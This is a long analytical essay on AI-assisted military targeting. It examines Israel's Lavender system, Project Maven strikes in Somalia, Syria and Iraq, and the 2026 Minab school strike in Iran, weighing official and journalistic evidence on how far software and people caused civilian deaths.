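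Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. said the limit fell to five at one point, which made attacks very difficult when a whole family was at home. B. said commanders then raised it. Sources said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. Officers said they usually attacked junior targets with unguided bombs to save more expensive ones, and that this meant destroying the whole house.

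A hypothetical example shows how these decisions and Lavender's errors each affect civilian deaths. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on homes, 90 of the targeted men are real operatives, and each strike kills the targeted man and five civilians. The strikes kill 600 people, of whom 510 are civilians (10 men whom the software wrongly marked and 500 others). If a perfect classifier replaced the 10 wrong names with real operatives, 500 civilians would still die. If the list stayed the same but commanders approved only strikes that killed no more than one bystander, at most 110 civilians would die, and there would probably be fewer strikes.

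US limits on civilian deaths were much stricter in the campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign in Iraq and Syria, said in 2021 that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. An attack that might kill 15 needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 deaths might be proportionate in some cases, but that an army could not set one number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike would be lawful. Under a fixed allowance for junior operatives, harm is weighed against military advantage only if someone does this separately for each strike.

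### Israel's reply

The IDF rejected the main claims in a statement on 3 April 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a particular person was one. The army described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gives analysts up-to-date information about members of armed groups. It said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. UPI reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender a few days later as a tool for collecting and analysing information. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

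The IDF said that its directives require an analyst to examine each case independently and verify that the person is a lawful target. It said that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm case by case, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that unguided bombs are standard weaponry that its pilots use with a high level of precision. It also accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and equipment among them. The officers partly agreed with this accusation, and described military sites close to civilian buildings and tunnels under hospitals and schools.

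If analysts did check targets independently, Lavender's errors would matter much less, and the 10 percent error rate would describe only an early stage of the work. Six officers' accounts also cannot represent every unit in a long war. The officers may have seen the worst weeks or the least careful target rooms. Some were angry about what they had done, which may have affected their memories, although B. defended the system's accuracy and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

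Much of the official statement is compatible with their account. A list of candidates is not a list of confirmed operatives, even if officers approve nearly every candidate after 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Officers could also have skipped an independent examination that a directive required, either on their own or because their superiors told them to. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need the instructions given to the target rooms and logs of how long analysts spent on each name and what they opened.

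The officers and the IDF contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. A lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, supports the officers' account. The speaker, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that learned from lists of known militants and found other people who resembled them. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the system to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He stressed that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture and the slides. He did not name Lavender, so the IDF could be describing a different program, but the lecture makes it hard to accept that the army had no system of this kind.

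The distinction also affects where an investigator should look for errors. If Lavender only cross-references records, its typical error would be a wrong or outdated entry, such as a phone number still listed under its previous owner. If it also scores people by resemblance, it can wrongly mark a man whose records are all correct. The officers described both kinds of error.

### What Israel's casualty database can show

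*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from an internal database in which Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate records militant deaths. The database lists 47,653 people whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas and PIJ. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the reporters could not verify.

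In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of these people as dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. These totals suggest that about 17 percent of the dead were militants and 83 percent were civilians. Including only the certain militant deaths raises the civilian share to 86 percent.

Both totals are probably too low. The database leaves out dead members whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. Recent studies suggest that the Health Ministry may have missed up to several tens of thousands of deaths. Israeli leaders had given much higher figures for militants killed, and in January 2025 the outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, put the number at 20,000. Even if his figure was right, about 62 percent of the 53,000 dead would have been civilians.

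The army first sent the reporters a statement that did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its reply and called the figures incorrect, but gave no alternative figures. It confirmed that the database exists.

The investigation also shows how unreliable human labels can be. Sources said that earlier official totals relied largely on officers' reports of how many "terrorists" their troops had killed. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians this way, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, found that the army had reported killing 200 terrorists in another area but could verify only 10 as Hamas operatives. If those accounts are accurate, B. had some reason to prefer a statistical system to soldiers' judgment. The comparison is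 loose, though, because the soldiers labelled people after killing them and had an incentive to count them as militants. Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, circulated a daily graph of militants killed as a measure of success, and a retired general, Itzhak Brik, said that the emphasis on numbers led officers to lie about them. The casualty figures are an example of Goodhart's law, and the same pressure could have corrupted labels that developers later used for training.

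The civilian share of deaths does not measure Lavender's precision. In the example of 100 strikes on homes, the civilian share is 85 percent with a list that is 90 percent precise and 83 percent with a perfect list. A much worse list could produce the same overall share if the strikes killed fewer bystanders. The total also includes deaths from shelling, ground fighting and attacks on other kinds of targets, and nobody has separated those from deaths in strikes based on Lavender's scores.

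The civilian share of deaths also stayed high after the period the officers described. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, on the Israeli offensive that began in March 2025. The data imply that about 94 percent of the people Israeli forces killed in the following months were civilians. Sources told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the army was no longer generating large numbers of junior human targets to bomb at home. If that was still true in 2025, the mass use of Lavender's lists cannot explain the later figure.

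If 33,300 names on Lavender's peak list belonged to real operatives, the database implies that at least 24,400 of them were either still alive in May 2025 or had died without the army identifying them. Most of the people Lavender correctly marked had therefore probably survived, so it would be a mistake to treat the 37,000 names as 37,000 strikes, or the 3,700 estimated errors as 3,700 deaths.

The names in the database would be far more useful than the totals. The army could count how many people on Lavender's list for a particular day, at the threshold then in force, appear in the captured membership documents. This check would not depend on phone surveillance, but it would be imperfect, because the documents may omit some members and include people who have left the group. Only the army can make the comparison, because the reporters obtained the totals without the names.

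## Project Maven's early strikes: Somalia, Barisha and al-Qaim

Israel denies that its software identifies militants, but a US official has said publicly that image recognition helped find the targets for one night's air strikes. That image recognition came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Reporters have linked Maven to civilian deaths in Somalia from December 2017, in Syria in 2019 and in Iraq in 2024. In each case it is hard to separate what the software did from what people decided. Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026.

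### From drone video to a map of targets

US drones were filming more than the military's staff could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), recounts a case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, chose to address this with computer vision, software that picks out objects in an image and labels them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how contractors trained the models on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, and how the military then ran them on live data in war zones.

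The project aimed to distinguish men, women and children, but its labels were coarse at first. An object could be as small as three pixels, and Microsoft, one of the contractors, found finer categories so difficult that it reduced them to two, people and vehicles. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. A model that labels someone only as a "person" has a target profile far broader than any lawful target specification, so someone still has to work out whether that person is a fighter.

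Google was an early partner, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work and the company did not renew its contract. Cukor then turned to Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System. The system uses the output of the image-recognition models but is a separate product. Manson calls it "Google Earth for war," a digital map with white dots that a user can click to see the coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. The latest public count she knew of was 179 data feeds, including radio intercepts and images.

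Suppose a drone films a truck. A Maven model marks it as a vehicle, and the system places a dot on the map, where an analyst can compare the detection with radar and intercepts from the same spot. If the analyst and the commander decide it is a target, the system proposes a weapon and a unit to deliver it. Stanley, a Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said commanders used to need eight or nine systems to go from identifying a target to acting on it, and could now do it in one. Moving information between the older systems took time, but it may also have given people more chances to notice a mistake.

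Image recognition is most useful for dynamic targeting. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets and needs it less for fixed sites already on a list. By 2026 the Maven Smart System also included Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Manson says language models speed up decisions but do not find targets in images.

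Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that he had also said a team of 20 using Maven and Palantir's system outperformed the 2,000 people who did targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A team of 20 splitting 1,000 recommendations in an hour would have 72 seconds for each. Together, the two claims show how easily the software could produce more recommendations than its users can check, though neither shows that a team has worked at that rate.

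### What the accuracy figures measure

The published accuracy figures are old and come from different conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Military Times attributes the 60 percent figure to Defense Department data. US officials also told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in deserts, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) gives western Iraq as an example of such terrain and says that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder the software.

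Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

These figures predate years of retraining, and no newer overall percentage appears to be public. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models had not been adapted to snow or tanks. US officers gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. Manson reports that the models improved. In one case the Americans found what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. A later effort to put Maven's models on drones had mixed results, and by summer 2025 the models could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time.

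It is also unclear what "60 percent accurate" means. If it is the share of real targets that Maven found, it doesn't measure how often Maven marked the wrong thing. Suppose a set of images contains 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, and the model finds six of the tanks. If it also mistakes 0.1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, about 86 percent of its marks will be correct, but if it mistakes 2 percent of them, only about 23 percent will be correct.

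Comparing the model's accuracy with that of analysts leaves out how many images each can examine. If analysts recognise 84 percent of the tanks in the images they examine but have time for only a fifth of the images, they will find about 17 percent of all the tanks. A model that recognises 60 percent and examines every image will find more than three times as many. That is a good reason to use the software to decide where people should look, but not to skip their review, since the model may also have marked many more things that are not tanks.

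A confidence score also needs testing where people will rely on it. In the US Air Force test disclosed in 2021, which was separate from Maven, about 75 in 100 of the program's identifications were wrong. An officer who read its 90 percent confidence as a probability would have expected 10 errors.

### Barisha, October 2019

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat, 35, home from the olive press where all three worked as labourers. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both Qurmos, blowing off Barakat's right arm and partly disabling his left hand.

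Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Manson's account with what Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

If that vehicle was the labourers', the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. Suppose 20 vehicles were on the roads near the village that night and one carried fighters. Even a perfect vehicle detector would mark all 20, including the 19 harmless ones. To judge whether a vehicle was a threat, someone had to find out who was in it and where it was going.

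The detection also widened the search from the compound to the roads around it, because fighters driving to al-Baghdadi's aid could have killed the soldiers on the ground. But nobody had followed the vehicle's journey, since nobody had noticed it earlier. Observers who had watched it leave an olive press might have judged it differently from a commander who learned of it only when it was close to his troops. If Maven had missed it too, the three men might have driven home unharmed.

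The public account does not show what the commander saw on a screen, how long he had, or whether anyone tried to identify the occupants. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either review covered how the vehicle came to the commander's attention.

### Somalia before and after Maven

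Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces fighting the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab were stationed. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the new footage should have been relatively similar to the training data. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. In Manson's words, "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". According to Baptist News Global, Jane Pinelis, who oversaw early tests of Maven, also said that the military needed to tolerate more risk.

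In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives his counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

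The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 are due to a higher average number of deaths per strike.

That second change could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The death counts are even less stable, because a single strike on a crowded house can add many deaths.

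The rise in strikes is too large to dismiss as chance, but it has an obvious cause apart from Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Under those restrictions, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

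The number of strikes was already rising before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before. Maven reached Somalia only in the last weeks of that year. About nine months of Shabibi's "before" period also fell under the looser rules, so his comparison does not separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the rules. Comparing March to December 2017 with the following year would be more informative, since the main rule change was already in place.

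Later years also suggest that policy drives the number of strikes. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years (about 6 a year), 219 in Trump's first term (about 55 a year) and 51 in Biden's four years (about 13 a year). The annual rate fell by three-quarters under Biden, while the military as a whole was using Maven more. Trump loosened the rules again after returning to office, and *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 124 strikes in 2025 alone. These totals do not show how much Maven contributed to strikes in Somalia in any given year, but its presence did not by itself produce a high rate.

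An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reached a similar view after reviewing 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia that Airwars had recorded between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

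The strike counts are uncertain. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars combines military statements, news reports, social media posts and documents released under freedom of information law. *Appendix A* (2023), a data appendix published by a human rights institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda from these records. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had claimed 245 of them. For the remaining quarter, someone had to judge from other evidence who carried out the strike.

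That judgment is hard in Somalia because other forces bomb there too. Horn Diplomat reports that a UN analysis found 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, with 57 civilian casualties, and classed only 14 as "US supported". Nearly all of that time falls within Shabibi's earlier period, for which Airwars attributed 64 strikes to the United States. If Airwars attributed too many strikes to US forces in those years, the real increase was steeper than the table shows, but if the UN missed American involvement, the table may be about right.

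The official figures are far lower. The Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress in June 2018 that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, and that Amnesty International disputed this after investigating five strikes. The War Horse reports that by 2020 Africa Command had accepted responsibility for four civilian deaths in Somalia, from strikes in April 2018 and February 2019. Airwars counted at least 79 in the two years that include those dates.

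Shabibi names the rule changes as another factor and does not claim that Maven caused the increase in strikes. He argues that the increase is consistent with Maven's goal of finding more targets faster, and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Looser rules allow more strikes only if staff have targets to propose, and Maven may have supplied some of them. It may also have helped analysts spot civilians and call off attacks, which would not appear in a count of strikes. When asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

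To choose between these possibilities, an investigator would need to compare strikes that used Maven's output with other strikes made under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### Al-Qaim, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother said it took the family two days to gather his remains.

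Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars describes this as the US military's first public statement of its kind about individual strikes.

The military accepted responsibility for al-Rawi's death in stages. In late 2024 it reported that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family, but the letter did not explain the strike. A Defense Department report that July confirmed the death of one man. Al-Rawi's brother said the family had received no compensation from the US military.

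Airwars and The Independent put these facts together in March 2026 and suggested that al-Rawi was the first civilian any military had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. His killing is clearly acknowledged, but the use of AI in the strike is inferred, because Moore spoke of the targets as a group and did not say which of them Maven had found or what people had added.

Central Command first told the reporters that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

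The more reliably strike files recorded the use of image recognition, the stronger the first answer is as evidence that nobody had used it. If files never recorded it, investigators would find "no indication" even after a strike that began with a Maven detection. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. These assessments are mainly meant to determine whether a strike harmed civilians, so investigators may never have asked whether image recognition was used.

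The second answer suggests that the file did not settle the matter. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, said the answer implies that the military does not keep a record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence that led to a strike. That may go too far, because Central Command must have had a list of targets to send aircraft to them, and it could presumably compare the time and place of al-Rawi's death with that list. It may have lacked a field in each record showing whether software had first pointed to the target. Or another unit or agency may have held the information, and the spokesperson did not have it.

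The two answers are compatible only if the first means that the file did not record whether AI was used, rather than that nobody used it. Either way, Central Command has not explained how Moore could credit Maven with helping to find the targets if nobody can connect its output to a particular strike.

Even a complete record of Maven's output might not explain al-Rawi's death. Central Command said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of civilian harm. If the car was the intended target, al-Rawi died because he was near it, and better vehicle recognition would have saved him only if it had also led someone to notice him. If the car was the wrong target, the mistake could have come from a false match, an intercept or an informant. The statements the reporters published don't explain why the missile hit that car. The figure of 30 percent accuracy in desert terrain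 shouldn't be applied to this strike either, because it describes the software's output before analysts checked it, and nobody has shown that the software marked the car.

Tracking AI use may be practical despite Central Command's answer. In 2025 Whitworth said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If such a notice stayed attached to a product when it entered the strike file, a later investigator could at least learn that software had been involved.

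Finding errors in strikes still requires people to investigate them. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times.

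## The Minab school strike, February 2026

Central Command could not say whether software had singled out the car in al-Qaim. But officials, all speaking anonymously, have described how a database entry led to the launch of the US missiles that hit a school in Iran two years later.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of the error is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, from September 2026. It relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who describe an accumulation of small, preventable failures. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

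Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also spoke of "a reported 168" that month, in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). In September, the Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and called the strike the century's deadliest American targeting error in terms of child casualties. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The later figures may be lower because early tolls after an explosion can count a victim twice.

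### A compound that became two places

The database entry for the site was originally correct. US intelligence had identified it years earlier as a military compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school was inside that compound until builders separated the two with walls and new entrances. According to Military Times, Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest the work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

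A Guard naval installation remained less than 100 yards from the school. The old site therefore included both an installation that US forces could probably attack lawfully and a school that they could not. Deleting the site's entry would have removed a real military site from the database, so someone had to redraw its boundary and create a separate entry for the school, which belonged on the no-strike list.

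Reuters found that the school had a website, was active on social media, and appeared in Iranian business listings. According to Semafor, military experts said officials would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

### The 2019 note

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a digital tool not linked to the main target database, so the remarks never reached the commanders who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

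That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which copies its entries to hundreds of nodes. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. Outdated target data was also a problem before the war with Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it was 10 or 20 years old.

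Replication spread the old label automatically, but a correction could spread only if someone entered it in the right system. The analyst had done the difficult part by recognising that the site had changed, but nobody did the clerical work that remained. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay to MARS, a DIA spokesperson pointed only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Its age can't fully explain the error, because seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and a year after a satellite had photographed the painted pitch. If the reported age is right, the planners' pictures may have shown a school, and either nobody examined them closely or reviewers saw what the label had led them to expect. According to Semafor, a reviewer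 without another image for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label, which partly excuses the mistake.

### How the site became a first-day target

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's target list because it defends the Strait of Hormuz and sometimes disrupts traffic there.

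Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, along with other candidates. The site was still classified as a Guard facility, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The recommendation didn't require sophisticated AI. Given the wrong label, any program or clerk sorting the candidates by owner and function would have put the site among the Guard's naval facilities.

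In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which included checking how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the investigation said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. That figure excludes the rest of the approval process, which also involves imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. People who assemble a list themselves have reasons to open individual files, and may notice an odd date or a missing picture. When software assembles the list, someone has to set aside time to check the files.

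Semafor's sources described a further stage, in which reviewers look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. The comparison could well have found the new walls, but it would have been run only if someone already had doubts about the site.

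### The checks that could have stopped it

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it asked for vetting of this target.

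Commanders may also have had a more general warning. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays July CNN reports that senior commanders ignored warnings in important databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was out of date. Officials told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike.

This seems to conflict with The Decoder's account, in which the crucial information never reached commanders. Both can be true if commanders were warned only that certain entries were old and never saw the 2019 note describing what had changed at Minab. They would then not have known that the building was a school, but they would have known that nobody had recently confirmed the entries they were relying on. This matters in judging their conduct, because ignoring a known gap in the evidence is worse than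 being unaware of it.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians whom US forces had misidentified. Their reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. Team members map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. Pete Hegseth then cut the teams, leaving fewer than 20 people across several of them and only one of the ten team members at Central Command.

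Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the staff cuts only partly explained the missing review, because there was also a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. They could not say whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. The old team would also have struggled with the volume. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, which is a little over six working days for ten people or more than 12 weeks for one. But mapping the civilian surroundings is the kind of work most likely to identify a school with its own website, and a team that could review only some of the targets might sensibly have started with those closest to homes and public buildings.

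### Why the wrong label passed every later step

A series of reviews can catch a mistake only if at least one reviewer uses evidence the mistake has not affected. Suppose five people examine a target in turn, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of catching a wrong label. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If the wrong label is in the database and four of the five check only whether the plan matches the database, those four cannot catch it, and the chance of missing it rises to the fifth person's 20 percent. If the fifth person also relies on the database, the error will get through even if all five do their jobs carefully.

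The later steps would have relied on the building's label as a Guard facility. A lawyer could correctly conclude that a Guard facility is a military objective. An officer estimating civilian harm might assume that the people inside were members of the Guard and underestimate the harm, so the proportionality check would also miss the error. A weapons specialist would choose a missile that would destroy the building. Because all of these conclusions depend on the same label, each specialist's signature would make the file look better supported than it was.

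At Minab, on the public evidence, the software passed on a description that people had written years earlier, and no recognition software mistook a school for a barracks. In the cases of the Tornado over Kuwait and the labourers' vehicle near Barisha, by contrast, a person or a system misjudged what a sensor had just detected.

For the same reason, Maven's published accuracy scores, which Military Times quoted in its report on Minab, are of little use in understanding this strike. They measure how well the software recognises objects in images, not whether the database entries it retrieves are correct.

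The scale of the campaign increased the number of out-of-date entries that could lead to a strike. The Arms Control Association, citing the White House, reports that US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The share of those targets based on badly out-of-date entries is unknown. If it were 1 percent, to take an illustrative figure, US forces would have attacked 10 wrong sites among the first 1,000 targets and about 130 by the end of that period. A faster process uses more entries and leaves less time to check each one, though it doesn't make the entries themselves less accurate.

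### Blame for AI, then for people, then for both

Suspicion quickly fell on AI. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, the language model inside Maven, and the press had reported that US forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In early March, 46 Senate Democrats asked the Pentagon for an explanation of the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target.

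Evidence for another explanation had already come out. On 11 March the New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Sources told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence. On 18 March Semafor published the strongest version of this view. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also thought the strike was "almost definitely" on coordinates that someone had supplied.

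Some published summaries were already treating AI as the established cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and writes its entries with software. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that "a US military AI system, reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". The explanation below that summary instead discusses Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models. According to the explanation, the assessed article reported no actual harm from AI, and the event is classed as a "hazard", the monitor's term for a risk that has not yet led to harm.

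The articles listed in the entry date from 18 and 19 March, when Semafor's sources were blaming people rather than AI. Most of them concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the monitor's note, one article, from the Italian outlet TPI, mentions a fatal error involving Claude, and the entry's summary may have drawn on it. The page carries a warning not to treat the text as the OECD's official view. Even so, a researcher who counted incidents from such headlines would record the children in Minab as victims of Claude, based on a claim that no investigator had made publicly.

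In May the Arms Control Association called the role of AI unclear. According to the same article, Central Command's preliminary assessment stated that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". In September, officials from the internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also cited the outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule and the loss of staff who worked on civilian harm.

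The March and September accounts are compatible. People wrote the label and failed to correct it, and others later trusted software to detect the error. On this evidence, Maven passed the error on and may have made reviewers less likely to find it. That would be an unusual case of automation bias, because the staff seem to have trusted the software to perform a check that it was not performing. Nothing in the public accounts shows that Claude chose the school or supplied the false description.

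This account rests on what unnamed officials told reporters, and some of them may have had reason to spread the blame. An intelligence officer might prefer to blame software, while someone at Central Command might prefer to blame the DIA's database or Hegseth's cuts. The strongest parts of the account are the physical evidence of the walls and the repeated reports of an uncorrected entry. The claim about overreliance is weaker because it depends on what staff were thinking, and there is no public record of what they saw on their screens or how long they looked.

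### Palantir's denial

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that neither the data in Maven nor the job of spotting faults in the intelligence was the company's responsibility. The spokesperson also said that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

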